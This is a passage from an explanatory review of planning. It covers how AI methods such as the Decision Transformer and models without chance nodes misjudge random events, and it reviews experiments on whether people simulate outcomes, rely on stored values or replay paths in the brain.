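The incorrect figure is higher than 0.6, so the agent goes to the forest. The better the agent behaved in the past, the larger the error. If the agent had hugged only teddies, the model would predict a reward of 1 for hugging. Rezende and colleagues mention a medical version, in which a model learns from hospital records that leaving hospital makes people healthy.

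The correct figure of 0.25 is still too low as a value for the forest, because it is the value of a plan that commits to the hug in advance. An agent that looks at the bear before deciding whether to hug it gets 0.5. Planning properly requires a chance node between the two actions, as with the driver who checks the traffic before choosing a route.

Rezende and colleagues found a way to add a chance event that takes little computation. Their model predicts which action the agent will *intend* to take on meeting the bear, rather than what the bear looks like, and treats this intention as the chance event. During training, the agent occasionally takes a random action instead of the intended one, so the model can learn what happens when the agent hugs a bear it meant to run from. In the record described above, the agent intends to hug half the time, and hugging is then worth 0.85. The other half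 of the time, running is better and is worth 0. The expected value of entering the forest is therefore 0.425, and the agent stays at home.

In one experiment, the researchers trained agents entirely on rollouts from models that had learned from this kind of 90% sensible behaviour. The agent trained on the uncorrected model expected a reward of more than 0.6 but received less, while the one trained on the corrected model expected and received the optimal reward. The uncorrected model also led to visibly lower scores in MiniPacman, a small maze game with randomly moving ghosts. Using the uncorrected model does no harm if the world has no chance events, or if the agent keeps behaving as it did when it collected the data.

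Looking further ahead can make this error worse. The value of "visit the forest" on its own is correct, because no later action has distorted it, so a search that stops there stays at home. The uncorrected model misled the agent only once the search was deep enough to include the hug. MuZero, which also predicts without chance nodes, did surprisingly well on AvoidFuzzyBear for a related reason. Its search averages the correct early value with the distorted later ones, and the correct value loses its influence only after many simulations. (Stochastic MuZero, a later version, has chance nodes.)

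### Mistaking luck for skill

Some systems do without a world model and learn to act from records of past behaviour. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, is a neural network that learns to predict which action someone took, given the situation and the return that followed. To use it, an engineer supplies the current situation, asks for a high return, and has the system take the action that the network predicts. In effect the network estimates

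p(a | s, R) ∝ p(a | s) × p(R | s, a)

where s is the situation, a the action and R the return. This measures how often an action accompanies a good result, and takes no account of what else the action might lead to.

Suppose the driver's log contains equal numbers of trips by bridge and by ring road, and every 20-minute trip went over the bridge. A network trained on the log and asked for a 20-minute trip will always take the bridge, and average 34 minutes. A longer log doesn't help, because it still contains no 20-minute trips by ring road. The log also contains the 90-minute trips, but asking for 20 minutes filters them out.

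Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, worked through a gambling example with three actions. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is also a gamble, but never pays exactly 1. If the records contain each action equally often, a third of the episodes that paid 1 came from the losing gamble. A network asked for a return of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time, and averages

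(1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1) ≈ −0.17

when it could have had 1 every time.

Paster and colleagues also proved when such a system can reliably deliver what the engineer asks for. Knowing that an episode met the request must give no extra information about how chance events turned out. "Take the bridge" meets this condition, but "arrive in 20 minutes" does not, because it implies that there was no accident.

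Their method, ESPER, applies this by grouping past episodes according to what the agent did. One network assigns the groups and a second uses them to predict what the world did next. Training penalises the first network whenever the groups improve those predictions. ESPER then labels each episode with its group's average return instead of its own. In the driver's log, every bridge trip would get the label 34 and every ring-road trip 30, so asking for the best available label leads to the ring road.

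The researchers compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that learns a value function from the same records. The highest possible average score on each task was 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four, against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle with random new tiles | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

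Each figure comes from only three training runs, but the differences are mostly much larger than the variation between runs. Paster and colleagues had to build these tests themselves because the usual benchmarks for learning from records, such as Atari games and simulated walking robots, involve little or no chance, so asking for a high return works well on them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a matching theoretical result. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that asking for a high return is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the world is nearly deterministic and the records cover expert behaviour.

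## The view that people simulate outcomes before choosing

Many psychologists think people plan in much the same way as the computer programs in the last two sections. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe search through a decision tree as the leading theory of human planning.

The best argument for the theory is that people can act sensibly in situations they have never met before, such as when a driver hears that the motorway exit is closed. But nobody can search a large tree of possible futures completely, so the theory also has to explain which ones people leave out.

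People may limit how far ahead they look. In a scheme called plan-until-habit, a person simulates a few steps and then relies on habit to judge the situation those steps would lead to. This would explain why people plan less deeply under time pressure, and why they shift from planning to habit as a task becomes familiar. In one experiment that Kuperwajs and colleagues review, people traced a path through disks scrolling down a touchscreen, earning more for larger disks. They coped with the speed by looking less far ahead or recalculating less often, rather than by calculating less precisely.

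People also seem to adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in problems that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. The researchers compared each person's moves before the first backtrack with those of eight simulated planners. At every level, the planner that looked only as far ahead as the problem required was usually the best match.

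Another shortcut is to break a task into parts. Someone travelling abroad can plan the trip to the airport separately from the trip to the hotel, which leaves two small decision trees instead of one large one. People can also simplify their picture of the problem before planning. A driver's mental map can leave out petrol stations unless the tank is nearly empty. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that most older studies overlooked this possibility because they assumed people plan with a complete and fixed picture of the task.

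### Stopping at a large loss

People may also prune the tree by abandoning a branch as soon as it looks bad. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested this on 46 volunteers, using six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and each key's destination from that box never changed. The volunteers practised until they could reliably reach a target box in a set number of moves. After that, every move either gained them 140 or 20 pence, or lost them 20 pence or a large amount. Each round started in a random box and lasted between two and eight moves.

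The large loss was 140 pence for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. In one three-move problem, the route through it went on to a small loss and then the largest gain:

| Large loss | Total through the large loss | Best total without it |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | −140 − 20 + 140 = −20 | −20 |
| 100 | −100 − 20 + 140 = +20 | −20 |
| 70 | −70 − 20 + 140 = +50 | −20 |

Someone who stops thinking ahead at the large loss doesn't consider the 140-pence gain that follows it. Stopping there costs them nothing in the first group, 40 pence in the second and 70 pence in the third.

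Huys and colleagues fitted several models to the choices. A model that searched every tree to the end matched 77% of the choices; guessing would match half. A second model had a fixed chance of stopping after each step and treating everything beyond it as worth zero. A third added a separate chance of stopping after a large loss, and fitted better still. Suppose a person stops after 20% of ordinary steps. A gain of 140 two steps beyond the current one counts as 0.8 × 0.8 × 140, or about 90. If the first of those steps is a large loss, and the person stops after half of all large losses, the gain counts as only 0.5 × 0.8 × 140 = 56.

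By the model's estimates, 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop looking ahead after a large loss than after other moves. The researchers found no sign that people pruned less when pruning cost them more, so they called it a reflex. The volunteers could still accept a large loss. Those in the 70-pence group usually took the good route in the three-move problem above, but avoided it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem.

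People weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this alone did not explain the results. Pruning improved the model's fit even after the researchers accounted for this weighting.

Stored values affected people's choices even in this task, which was designed for planning. The best model matched 91% of choices, and it had to include these values as well as search. With one move left in a certain box, people could gain 20 or lose 20, and they chose the loss about 40% of the time. The losing move led to a box from which they had often gone on to win 140, though now they had no moves left to do so.

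The 91% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers calculated it on the same choices they had used to fit the model. Better evidence of planning comes from the half of the rounds in which people had to enter their last two to four moves together, so they couldn't wait to see where each one led. But each move had only one possible result, so the task didn't test whether people weigh several possible outcomes of one action.

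### Four in a row

A task with only six boxes leaves little room for skill, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied 4-in-a-row in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. The game has far too many positions for anyone to search completely.

Their model first scores a board by counting patterns, such as partly completed lines:

V(board) = Σ wᵢ × nᵢ + noise

Here nᵢ is the number of times pattern i appears and wᵢ is its weight. The model then improves this rough score by best-first search, which always extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model first evaluates White's replies to the higher-scoring move, which lead to boards worth 5.2, 4.8 and 0.3 to Black. White will pick the reply worth 0.3, so the score of Black's move falls from 2.3 to 0.3. The search then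 extends the other move, which now has the higher score.

Three other features make the model play more like a person. It prunes moves with low scores, and the random noise makes its judgements vary. It also drops some patterns at random before each move, so it can miss an obvious threat, as a distracted player might.

The researchers fitted the model to 40 people, and it exactly predicted 40.8% of the moves they had held back for testing. On the empty 4-by-9 board, a random guess would be right one time in 36. The size of the model's search tree correlated with how long people took to move, at 0.35 on average. In a separate experiment with ten players, the squares the model searched correlated with the squares people looked at, at 0.54. The response times and gaze data support the search theory more strongly than the choices do, because the researchers fitted the model only to choices.

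In another experiment, 30 people played five sessions. Their planning depth, measured as the length of the best line of play in the fitted model's tree, rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their average Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, rose by about 90 points. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The weights on the patterns did not improve. Among 1,000 people who played a phone version, planning also deepened with practice, but the weights improved too, perhaps because those players started with worse ones.

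People's estimated search depth increased with the time limit per move (5, 10 or 20 seconds), as expected, but they did not play better with more time. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper search.

The model usually fits best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players report or earlier studies found. Its search stops at a random point, so it often continues after further search no longer affects the model's choice. The difference in estimated depth between two players is therefore more trustworthy than the estimate of how many moves ahead either one looks.

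Beginners may hardly search at all. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 302 people played unfamiliar board games for the first time. A model that looked one move ahead and scored the results by simple rules (make progress towards winning, block the opponent) predicted their moves better than one that searched about five moves deep. The one-move model was the best of three models in 37 of 41 games. The exceptions included some games in which the first player to complete a line loses.

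People who look only one move ahead when choosing may still imagine long futures, giving little thought to each imagined move. Another 238 people judged who was likely to win such games before playing them. Their answers fitted a model that simulates about six complete games, choosing each move with the same one-step rule. This model accounted for 81% of the variation in average judgements, against 65% for the version with deeper search.

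### When thinking is worth the time

A simulation can improve a decision only if it could change the choice. Suppose a driver estimates that the ring road takes 30 minutes and the side streets take 33. The driver hasn't thought the side streets through, and doing so is equally likely to lower the estimate to 25 minutes or raise it to 41. Half the time the driver would switch and save 5 minutes, so thinking is worth

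(0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 0) = 2.5 minutes

Thinking about the side streets is worth doing if it takes one minute, but not if it takes three. If the new estimate would instead be either 31 or 35 minutes, the driver would take the ring road in both cases, so thinking about the side streets would have no value, even though it would make the estimate more accurate.

The traffic report in the previous section had value for the same reason, but the driver learned something new from it. When thinking, the driver only works out what follows from things they already know.

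Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether people spend their thinking time accordingly. They used about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess and a strong chess program, Stockfish. For each position, they found the move that Stockfish preferred after looking one step ahead and the best move it found after a search to depth 15. They defined the benefit of computation as

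ΔU = U(move after deep search) − U(move after shallow search)

where U is the estimated chance of winning, taken from the deep search in both cases. When the two searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero. It is large in a position where capturing a pawn with the queen looks best at first, but allows the opponent to force checkmate.

Players thought for longer when the benefit was larger, at all 11 time limits. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games and about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games. The relationship was modestly stronger in better players.

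A player can't know the benefit of thinking before doing it, so the researchers also estimated an expected benefit. They treated the quick score of each of five candidate moves as uncertain, and averaged the gain over the scores that a deeper search might produce. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better. Players even took longer over positions where deep search could have changed the choice but didn't. The estimate still assumes players know more than they could, because the researchers used the deep search to set how uncertain each quick score was.

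Thinking also uses up time on the clock, which can lower a player's chance of winning. Russek and colleagues measured this effect by comparing how often players with different amounts of time left went on to win. Each extra second lowered the chance of winning by more as a player spent longer on a move, which fits the finding that thinking time levelled off as the benefit of thinking increased. Players were further from the ideal in how they spread their time within a game. An ideal player would move faster as the clock ran down, but real players were slowest in the middle of the game.

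The study shows that people tend to think when thinking is useful, but not how they recognise when it is. Russek and colleagues say players might estimate the benefit directly or follow a simpler rule that gives similar results. Decisions also take longer when there are more options or the options are harder to tell apart, which could produce a similar curve.

### Networks that learn when to think

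Deciding whether to think about a choice could itself take a lot of thought, as could deciding whether to think about that decision, and so on. One way to avoid this regress is to learn from experience when thinking is worth the effort.

A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, can learn to simulate outcomes before choosing in a small maze. In each 20-second episode, it has to find a hidden goal and then return to it as often as possible from random starting points. Each move takes 400 milliseconds. Instead of moving, the network can take 120 milliseconds to run a rollout, which simulates up to eight moves. Its own policy chooses these moves, and a learned world model predicts their results. The network then receives the simulated moves as input, along with whether they reached the goal.

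The network's design doesn't specify when to run a rollout. After millions of episodes, the network ran one on about 30% of its steps, mostly when it was far from the goal or had just arrived at a new starting point. A rollout that reached the goal made the network more likely to take the first imagined move, and one that failed made it less likely. Performance fell when the researchers prevented rollouts, and also when they shuffled the timing of rollouts without changing the number.

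In the same mazes, 94 people also paused longest far from the goal and at the start of a new trip. From move to move, a person's thinking time correlated only weakly with the network's probability of running a rollout (about 0.19, and 0.07 after controlling for distance to the goal).

This network chooses when to imagine, but its policy determines what it imagines. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, trained a network that also chooses which information to gather. Each mental action gets one piece of information and incurs a small penalty. In a choice between snacks, for example, the network can get a noisy estimate of one snack's value. It learned to sample the snack it had sampled least and, when there were three, to stop sampling the worst. People's eye movements showed both patterns.

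Chen and colleagues also used a planning task in which people had 15 seconds to find the most rewarding path through a branching diagram. The points at each location appeared only while a person looked at it, so eye movements showed the order in which people examined the locations. The network likewise received a location's points only when it queried that location. People and the network both concentrated on locations near the start and extended paths that had already collected many points. Both also went back to locations they had already examined, which a searcher with a perfect memory would not need to do.

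People and the network also differed. People moved back to the previous location more often than chance would predict, but the network did not. The network raised its estimate of a step that led to a reward but did not lower its estimate of a step that led to a loss, so its search was more optimistic than the Bellman equation requires.

Some of the resemblance came from the design, since the network could not examine a location before the one leading to it and so had to plan forwards. People also had to look at the points to learn them, so some of the eye movements that resemble mental search may be ordinary reading. But people's preference for high-scoring paths suggests that they were adding up points as they went.

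### Why a good fit does not prove search

A search model can predict people's choices even if the people did not search. Some researchers have argued that more elaborate kinds of stored values could produce the choices that others attribute to simulation in the two-step task, a standard laboratory test of planning. Similarly, a game player may recognise a familiar pattern and move at once, and a model that reaches the same move by searching will still seem to explain it.

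Networks trained to predict people's moves directly from the board show another limit of search models. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* did this with almost 11 million phone games of 4-in-a-row. Where such a network predicts people better than the search model does, the search model is missing something. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the comparison led them to change the search model, for example by adding a preference for certain opening moves and adjusting how it plays endgames.

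Kuperwajs and colleagues report that nobody has yet produced a step-by-step model of how people plan in chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud, and found no difference in how stronger and weaker players searched. But the stronger players were better at rebuilding positions from memory, which suggests that they rely on recognising patterns. Later experiments suggested that search plays a larger role. Playing under time pressure or while counting backwards, which should interfere with search more than with recognition, affected experts more than novices. Some researchers have proposed that players progress from novice to expert through deeper search, and from expert to grandmaster through better pattern recognition.

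## The view that people rely on values worked out beforehand

A chess player who recognises a position and moves at once may still be making a farsighted choice. The player has seen how similar positions turned out, and a stored estimate of a position's value can reflect events many moves later. On this view, people do most of their looking ahead while they are learning, and only recall the stored values when they choose.

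Looking up a stored value takes no longer when the consequences are distant, whereas the number of paths to simulate multiplies with every step. Stored values can also be very accurate if the world stays the same. It is harder to explain on this view how people cope when the world changes.

### Learning from prediction errors

A model-free learner adjusts its stored values using the *prediction error*, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected:

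δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and V is the stored value. The learner then multiplies this error by the learning rate α and adds the result to the value of the current state.

The driver with a stored value of −29.5 for the motorway can apply the same rule to whole trips. If a trip takes 40 minutes, the prediction error is −40 − (−29.5) = −10.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value falls to −30.55. If the exit then closes for good, so that the motorway averages 32.5 minutes, the driver needs about 13 more trips, on average, before the stored value drops below the back road's −32, while a driver who plans can switch on the first morning.

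Values can also spread backwards through a series of states. Suppose a person always goes from A to B to C, where there is a reward of 10, and the discount is 0.9. The correct values are 10 for C, 9 for B and 8.1 for A. A learner that starts from zero with a learning rate of 0.5 changes only C's value on the first trip, raising it to 5. The second trip raises B's value to 2.25, and the third raises A's to about 1. After many trips A's value approaches 8.1, and the learner can then choose A over some other starting point without thinking about B or C.

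If the reward at C falls to 2, and the person discovers this by starting a trip at C, the stored value of A stays at 8.1. Psychologists test for this kind of mistake with *outcome devaluation* (described in Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015, *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*). An animal learns to press two levers for two flavours of food. Then, away from the levers, the experimenter feeds it one of the flavours and makes it ill. When the animal returns to the levers, which no longer release food, a model-free animal would press both equally. Animals with moderate training prefer the lever for the flavour that is still good, but after long training they can lose this preference. Simple stored values therefore explain the behaviour of the overtrained animals but not that of the moderately trained ones.

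### A stored table of future states

The *successor representation*, the stored table of how often to expect each state after each other state, is an attempt to get this flexibility without simulation. In symbols, as *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* sets out, the entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after starting in s. The value of a state is then

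V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward in state s′.

In the example, the row for A contains 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for C. With a reward of 10 at C and nothing elsewhere, A is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. When the reward at C falls to 2, the value of A falls to 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, even if the person hasn't been back to A. The calculation takes one multiplication per state, and the person doesn't have to imagine the journey from A to C.

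The table can also account for chance. If B leads to C only 70% of the time and otherwise to another state, D, the row for A contains 0.567 for C and 0.243 for D. A person with this table can weigh both futures by their probabilities without imagining either.

But the table is wrong if the paths change. Suppose B starts leading to D every time, and D has no reward. A is now worth nothing, but its row still has 0.81 under C, so the person still values A at 8.1 (or 1.62 after the fall in reward). Learning that B now leads to D doesn't correct the row for A. In the usual version of the theory, the person has to travel from A several more times, using prediction errors to correct the row. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, point out that researchers have mostly assumed this learning rule without testing it against alternatives.

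A successor representation can also give wrong values when a new reward should change the person's choices along the way. Suppose the person can choose between C and D at B and has always chosen C. The row for A then has a zero under D, so a reward of 20 at D adds nothing to the value of A, although A would be worth 16.2 if the person chose D. The method therefore works best where routes are stable and only the goals change.

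Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) argue in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* that much of the classic evidence for planning fits this account equally well. Blodgett's rats, for example, could have learned a table of which places followed which while the maze was empty, then combined it with the value of the food when food appeared. An experimenter has to change the paths to separate the two accounts.

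In the first experiment by Momennejad and colleagues, 58 people each played 20 games. They first watched sequences of three images that ended in different rewards, and rated which starting image was better. Next, they saw sequences that began at the middle image. In some games the rewards at the two ends had swapped, and in others the paths from the middle images to the ends had swapped. Either change made the other starting image the better one. They then rated the starting images again, without having seen them since the change.

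A person with only stored values would keep the old preference whether the rewards or the paths had swapped, and a full planner would reverse it equally in both cases. A person with only a successor representation would reverse it when the rewards had swapped but not when the paths had. People revised their preferences in both cases, but more when the rewards had swapped, and they took longer to answer when the paths had swapped. The researchers could explain this by combining a successor representation with some planning, with the planning most useful after the paths had swapped. The same asymmetry appeared in a second experiment, in which people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle.

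A planner that learns about rewards faster than about paths could produce a similar asymmetry. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for paths. But people in the 2017 experiment learned the new rewards no sooner than the new paths, which counts against this explanation.

### The two-step task

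The best-known attempt to measure how much people plan is the two-step task. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced it. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. At the first stage, they had two seconds to choose between two Tibetan characters, here called X and Y. The choice led to one of two second-stage screens, say pink or blue, and each screen offered another choice between two characters. That second choice won either a pound coin, of which the person kept 20%, or nothing.

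X led to the pink screen 70% of the time (the common transition) and to the blue screen 30% of the time (the rare transition). For Y, the percentages were reversed. These probabilities never changed, but each second-stage character's chance of giving a reward drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning. They knew in advance that each first-stage character led mainly to one screen, but had to work out which one.

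The informative trials are the ones on which somebody chooses X, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner raises the stored value of X, because choosing X ended in a reward. A planner raises its estimate of the blue screen and notes that Y is the better way to get there. If both screens seemed to be worth 0.5 and the win raises blue to 0.6, the planner calculates

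X: (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.53

Y: (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.57

So the model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat X, and the planner becomes more likely to switch to Y.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | repeats | repeats |
| Rare transition, win | repeats | switches |
| Common transition, no win | switches | switches |
| Rare transition, no win | switches | repeats |

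People used both stored values and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect was stronger after a common transition. Daw and colleagues also fitted a model that scored each option by a weighted average of its stored value and its planned value. The median weights were 61% for stored values and 39% for planning, but they varied widely between people.

The 39% shows that people used their knowledge of which character led where, but they could have done so without imagining anything when they chose. The common and rare transitions stay the same throughout the task, so a successor representation leads to the same choices as planning. The task therefore can't show that people made 39% of their choices by simulation.

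### Habits that look like planning

A person with no table of future states might still look like a planner. Akam and colleagues simulated a learner that uses the result of the last trial as a cue for its next choice. Through model-free learning, it comes to choose Y after a win on the blue screen, X after a win on the pink one, and the opposite after a loss. These choices match the planner's in the table above, but they come from a fixed habit.

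On the original task, this learner produces only a weak version of the planner's pattern. A second simulated learner, which keeps a running estimate of which screen is better and has a fixed response to each possibility, comes much closer. Researchers can still tell both learners from a planner. The first learner's choice depends only on the last trial, while a planner's also depends on earlier trials. For the second learner, simulated data show that a planning model fits its choices less well than it fits a real planner's. Akam and colleagues accept that people do plan when the task has been explained to them.

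They also found that planning gave almost no advantage in the original task. With the best possible settings, a simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner won on 55.8%, compared with 50% for choosing at random at both stages. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports the same problem. The task may therefore understate how much people plan when planning would help them.

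Making the task more predictable, the obvious remedy, can create a new error. In a simplified version, a model-free learner also seemed to take the transition into account. When this learner strongly prefers one option, that option is usually correct, and correct choices lead to wins more often after common transitions. The learner then repeats the choice because it already preferred it, which looks like planning in the standard analysis. Adding a measure of whether the choice was correct removes the error.

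Another remedy is to swap the common and rare transitions occasionally, as in the mouse experiment in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. A fixed rule such as "after a win on blue, choose Y" then stops working, but a planner can adapt. But when Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia (2022) tried such swaps with 42 people, the task was too complex for most of them.

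### Planning that looks like habit

Researchers can also mistake planning for habit. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue that much of the behavior that looks habitual comes from people planning with a wrong idea of how the task works.

Suppose somebody thinks the latest transition is the best guide to where X leads. After a rare transition from X to the blue screen and a win, this person believes blue is good and X leads to blue, so they choose X again. An observer would call this choice model-free, although the person is planning. When Akam and colleagues simulated a planner that relied heavily on the latest transition, its choices depended more on the reward alone than on the combination of reward and transition.

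Feher da Silva and Hare came to this idea through an unexpected result. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes an earlier experiment on habits in which rewards sometimes had a negative effect that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task, and replaced the abstract instructions with a story. In one version, participants were musicians who visited two mountains and played the flute to genies in the hope of a gold coin. Participants given the new instructions showed no evidence of model-free learning.

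This result has not fully held up. Researchers in Madrid later repeated the genie version with 59 people, compared with 24 in the original, and again found a mixture of planning and model-free choice. Leaving out people who had given wrong answers to questions about the task made little difference.

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified task with fixed transitions and told them almost nothing about how it worked. In the first session of 300 trials, a win made people repeat their choice whether the transition was common or rare, as a model-free learner would. By the third session, only 10 of the 67 showed clear signs of planning. Models that planned with one of three mistaken ideas of the task fitted the choices worse than the standard models did, so these people seem to have relied on stored values.

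The participants had still learned something about the transitions. Even in the first session, they pressed the second-stage key in about 400 milliseconds after a common transition and 514 after a rare one, evidently because they were preparing for the screen that usually came next. Most of them did not use this knowledge when choosing, but planning increased sharply after the researchers explained the task before a fourth session.

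People therefore seem to rely on stored values when they have to work out a task for themselves and to plan much more once someone has explained it. They may also adjust to what a task rewards, as Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) argue in *When models matter*.

### Searching a little, then looking up the rest

Planning and stored values can also work together in a single choice. The plan-until-habit scheme does this by adding a stored value to the rewards from n simulated steps:

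r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(state after n steps)

How many steps ahead a person looks determines which changes they can take into account. In the chain from A to C, suppose the reward at C has fallen to 2 and the person has corrected the value of C but not that of B. Looking one step ahead from A gives an outdated value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, while looking two steps ahead gives the correct value of 0.81 × 2 = 1.62.

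The "planner" in the two-step task is already a compromise of this kind. It searches one step ahead, to the pink and blue screens, and evaluates each screen using a value learned from prediction errors. So the task can't show whether people search further.

### Updating values before the next choice

A person can also use a model of the world as soon as a reward arrives, before the next choice. Somebody who finds only 2 at C could think back to B and lower its value to 1.8, then to A and lower its value to 1.62. The next time the person is at A, the stored value is already correct. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that people seem to simulate while choosing, on receiving a reward, and during rest.

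Daw and colleagues suggested something similar to explain their brain scans. Activity in the ventral striatum, an area that researchers usually associate with model-free learning, reflected both strategies in roughly the same proportions as people's choices did. One possible reason is that people use their model of the task to train their stored values, as some computer programs do by learning from imagined experience. People may also use a model to decide which stored value should get credit for a reward, as *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment*, by Moran, Keramati and colleagues, suggests. For example, after a win that followed a rare transition, a person could raise the stored value of Y instead of X. Their next choice would look like planning, though they had done the planning before they faced the choice.

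The most direct evidence comes from replay, in which brain activity runs through a series of states that the person is not currently in. In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues (2020) used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, to look for replay in 40 people. They trained a program to recognise the activity that went with each image in a task, then checked whether these patterns followed one another in the task's order.

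Replay was stronger after surprising outcomes, when there is most to learn. People who replayed more after outcomes also adapted their choices more flexibly, which fits the idea that they used the outcomes to revise their plans. People who replayed more during rest were less flexible, as one would expect if people turn plans into fixed habits during rest. Both findings are correlations between people, so they don't show that replay caused the differences in flexibility.

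Reviewers of the paper suggested that the apparent replay might be only a lingering trace of the last image. Eldar and colleagues replied that images shown before an outcome were still detectable after it, while images that ended a trial were not detectable after a similar delay. This makes a simple visual trace less likely. The researchers could not tell where in the brain the activity came from.

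The order of replay is less clear. If people use replay to update the values of earlier states after a reward, it should run backwards, from C to B to A. In 2021, Liu and colleagues reported backward replay after rewards, including replay of paths other than the one people had just taken. But Eldar and colleagues found mainly forward replay, contrary to the theory they were testing.

Findings about replay during rest also conflict, as earlier experiments had linked it to more flexible choices, not less flexible ones. Eldar and colleagues think differences between the tasks may explain this. In the earlier experiments, people had several minutes to revise a preference, so a few updates during a break could be enough. The task Eldar and colleagues used required people to switch between different sets of responses from one trial to the next, and a single set of stored values would be little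 help with that, even if it had just been updated.

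## Brain recordings and lesions: does simulation happen at the moment of choice?

Someone who replays a path after a reward or during rest can have its value ready before the next choice. To find out whether people also simulate while they are choosing, researchers examine brain activity in the short interval between seeing the options and picking one. The rival accounts make different predictions about that interval:

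| Account | What the brain should represent just before a choice |
|---|---|
| Stored values | The options and their values, but not the states they lead to |
| Successor representation | Several future states together, with likelier and nearer ones more strongly active |
| Simulation | Future states one after another, in the order of the path |

Much of this research concerns the hippocampus, a structure deep inside each temporal lobe that is important for memory and for finding one's way.

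### Rats approaching a fork

The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that each fire mainly when an animal is in one place. If a cell for the left arm of a maze fires while the rat is still in the central corridor, its activity represents a place where the rat isn't. In early recordings, this kind of activity swept ahead of rats that had stopped at a choice point and were looking from side to side. The sweeps came about once a second at most, which is too slow for an animal that has to decide while running.

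Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) reported a much faster pattern in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*. They recorded from 12 rats in a forked maze, where the rats had to choose the correct arm without a signal. As a rat approached the fork, cells for the left arm and cells for the right arm sometimes fired on alternate cycles, at about eight cycles a second. Each cycle lasted about 125 milliseconds, in which a rat running at 50 centimetres a second covers about 6 centimetres.

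The alternation was intermittent. The researchers found 141 stretches of at least four consecutive cycles that switched between the arms. When they tested each stretch against shuffled data, 93 were unlikely to be chance. Individual cells were also more likely to skip every other cycle when the rat was approaching the fork than when it was coming back, as one would expect if the pattern is related to choosing.

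However, the decoded activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat took. The rat could still have been planning, because considering both arms requires representing both, but it is unclear whether the activity affected the choice. Cells for opposite heading directions alternated in the same way. A later review from the same group, *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, suggests that the hippocampus may produce alternatives to present experience in general, not only forecasts. The recordings show that the rat's brain represented both possible paths, but not that it compared how good they were.

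Replay in resting animals is even harder to connect with the animal's next choice. *Awake replay* (2025), a review of the rodent evidence, finds only marginal support for the idea that replay helps an awake animal with its next decision. It favours the view that replay lets the animal practise for later occasions and marks memories for storage during sleep. But in one experiment on rats learning an alternation task, joint replay in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex during pauses distinguished the correct next path from the alternative.

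### How researchers decode a thought

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so they use a decoder, a program that learns which pattern of brain activity goes with which picture. They show the person each picture many times on its own, train the decoder on some of the recordings, and test it on the rest. Then they apply it to recordings from the seconds before a choice, when the pictures of the outcomes are not on the screen. If the decoder detects the pattern for an outcome more often than expected by chance, the person's brain was probably representing that outcome.

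Detecting a sequence takes a further step. Let A(t) and B(t) be how strongly the activity at time t resembles the patterns for two pictures, where A comes before B on the path. A simple measure of forward order is

corr[A(t), B(t + lag)] − corr[B(t), A(t + lag)]

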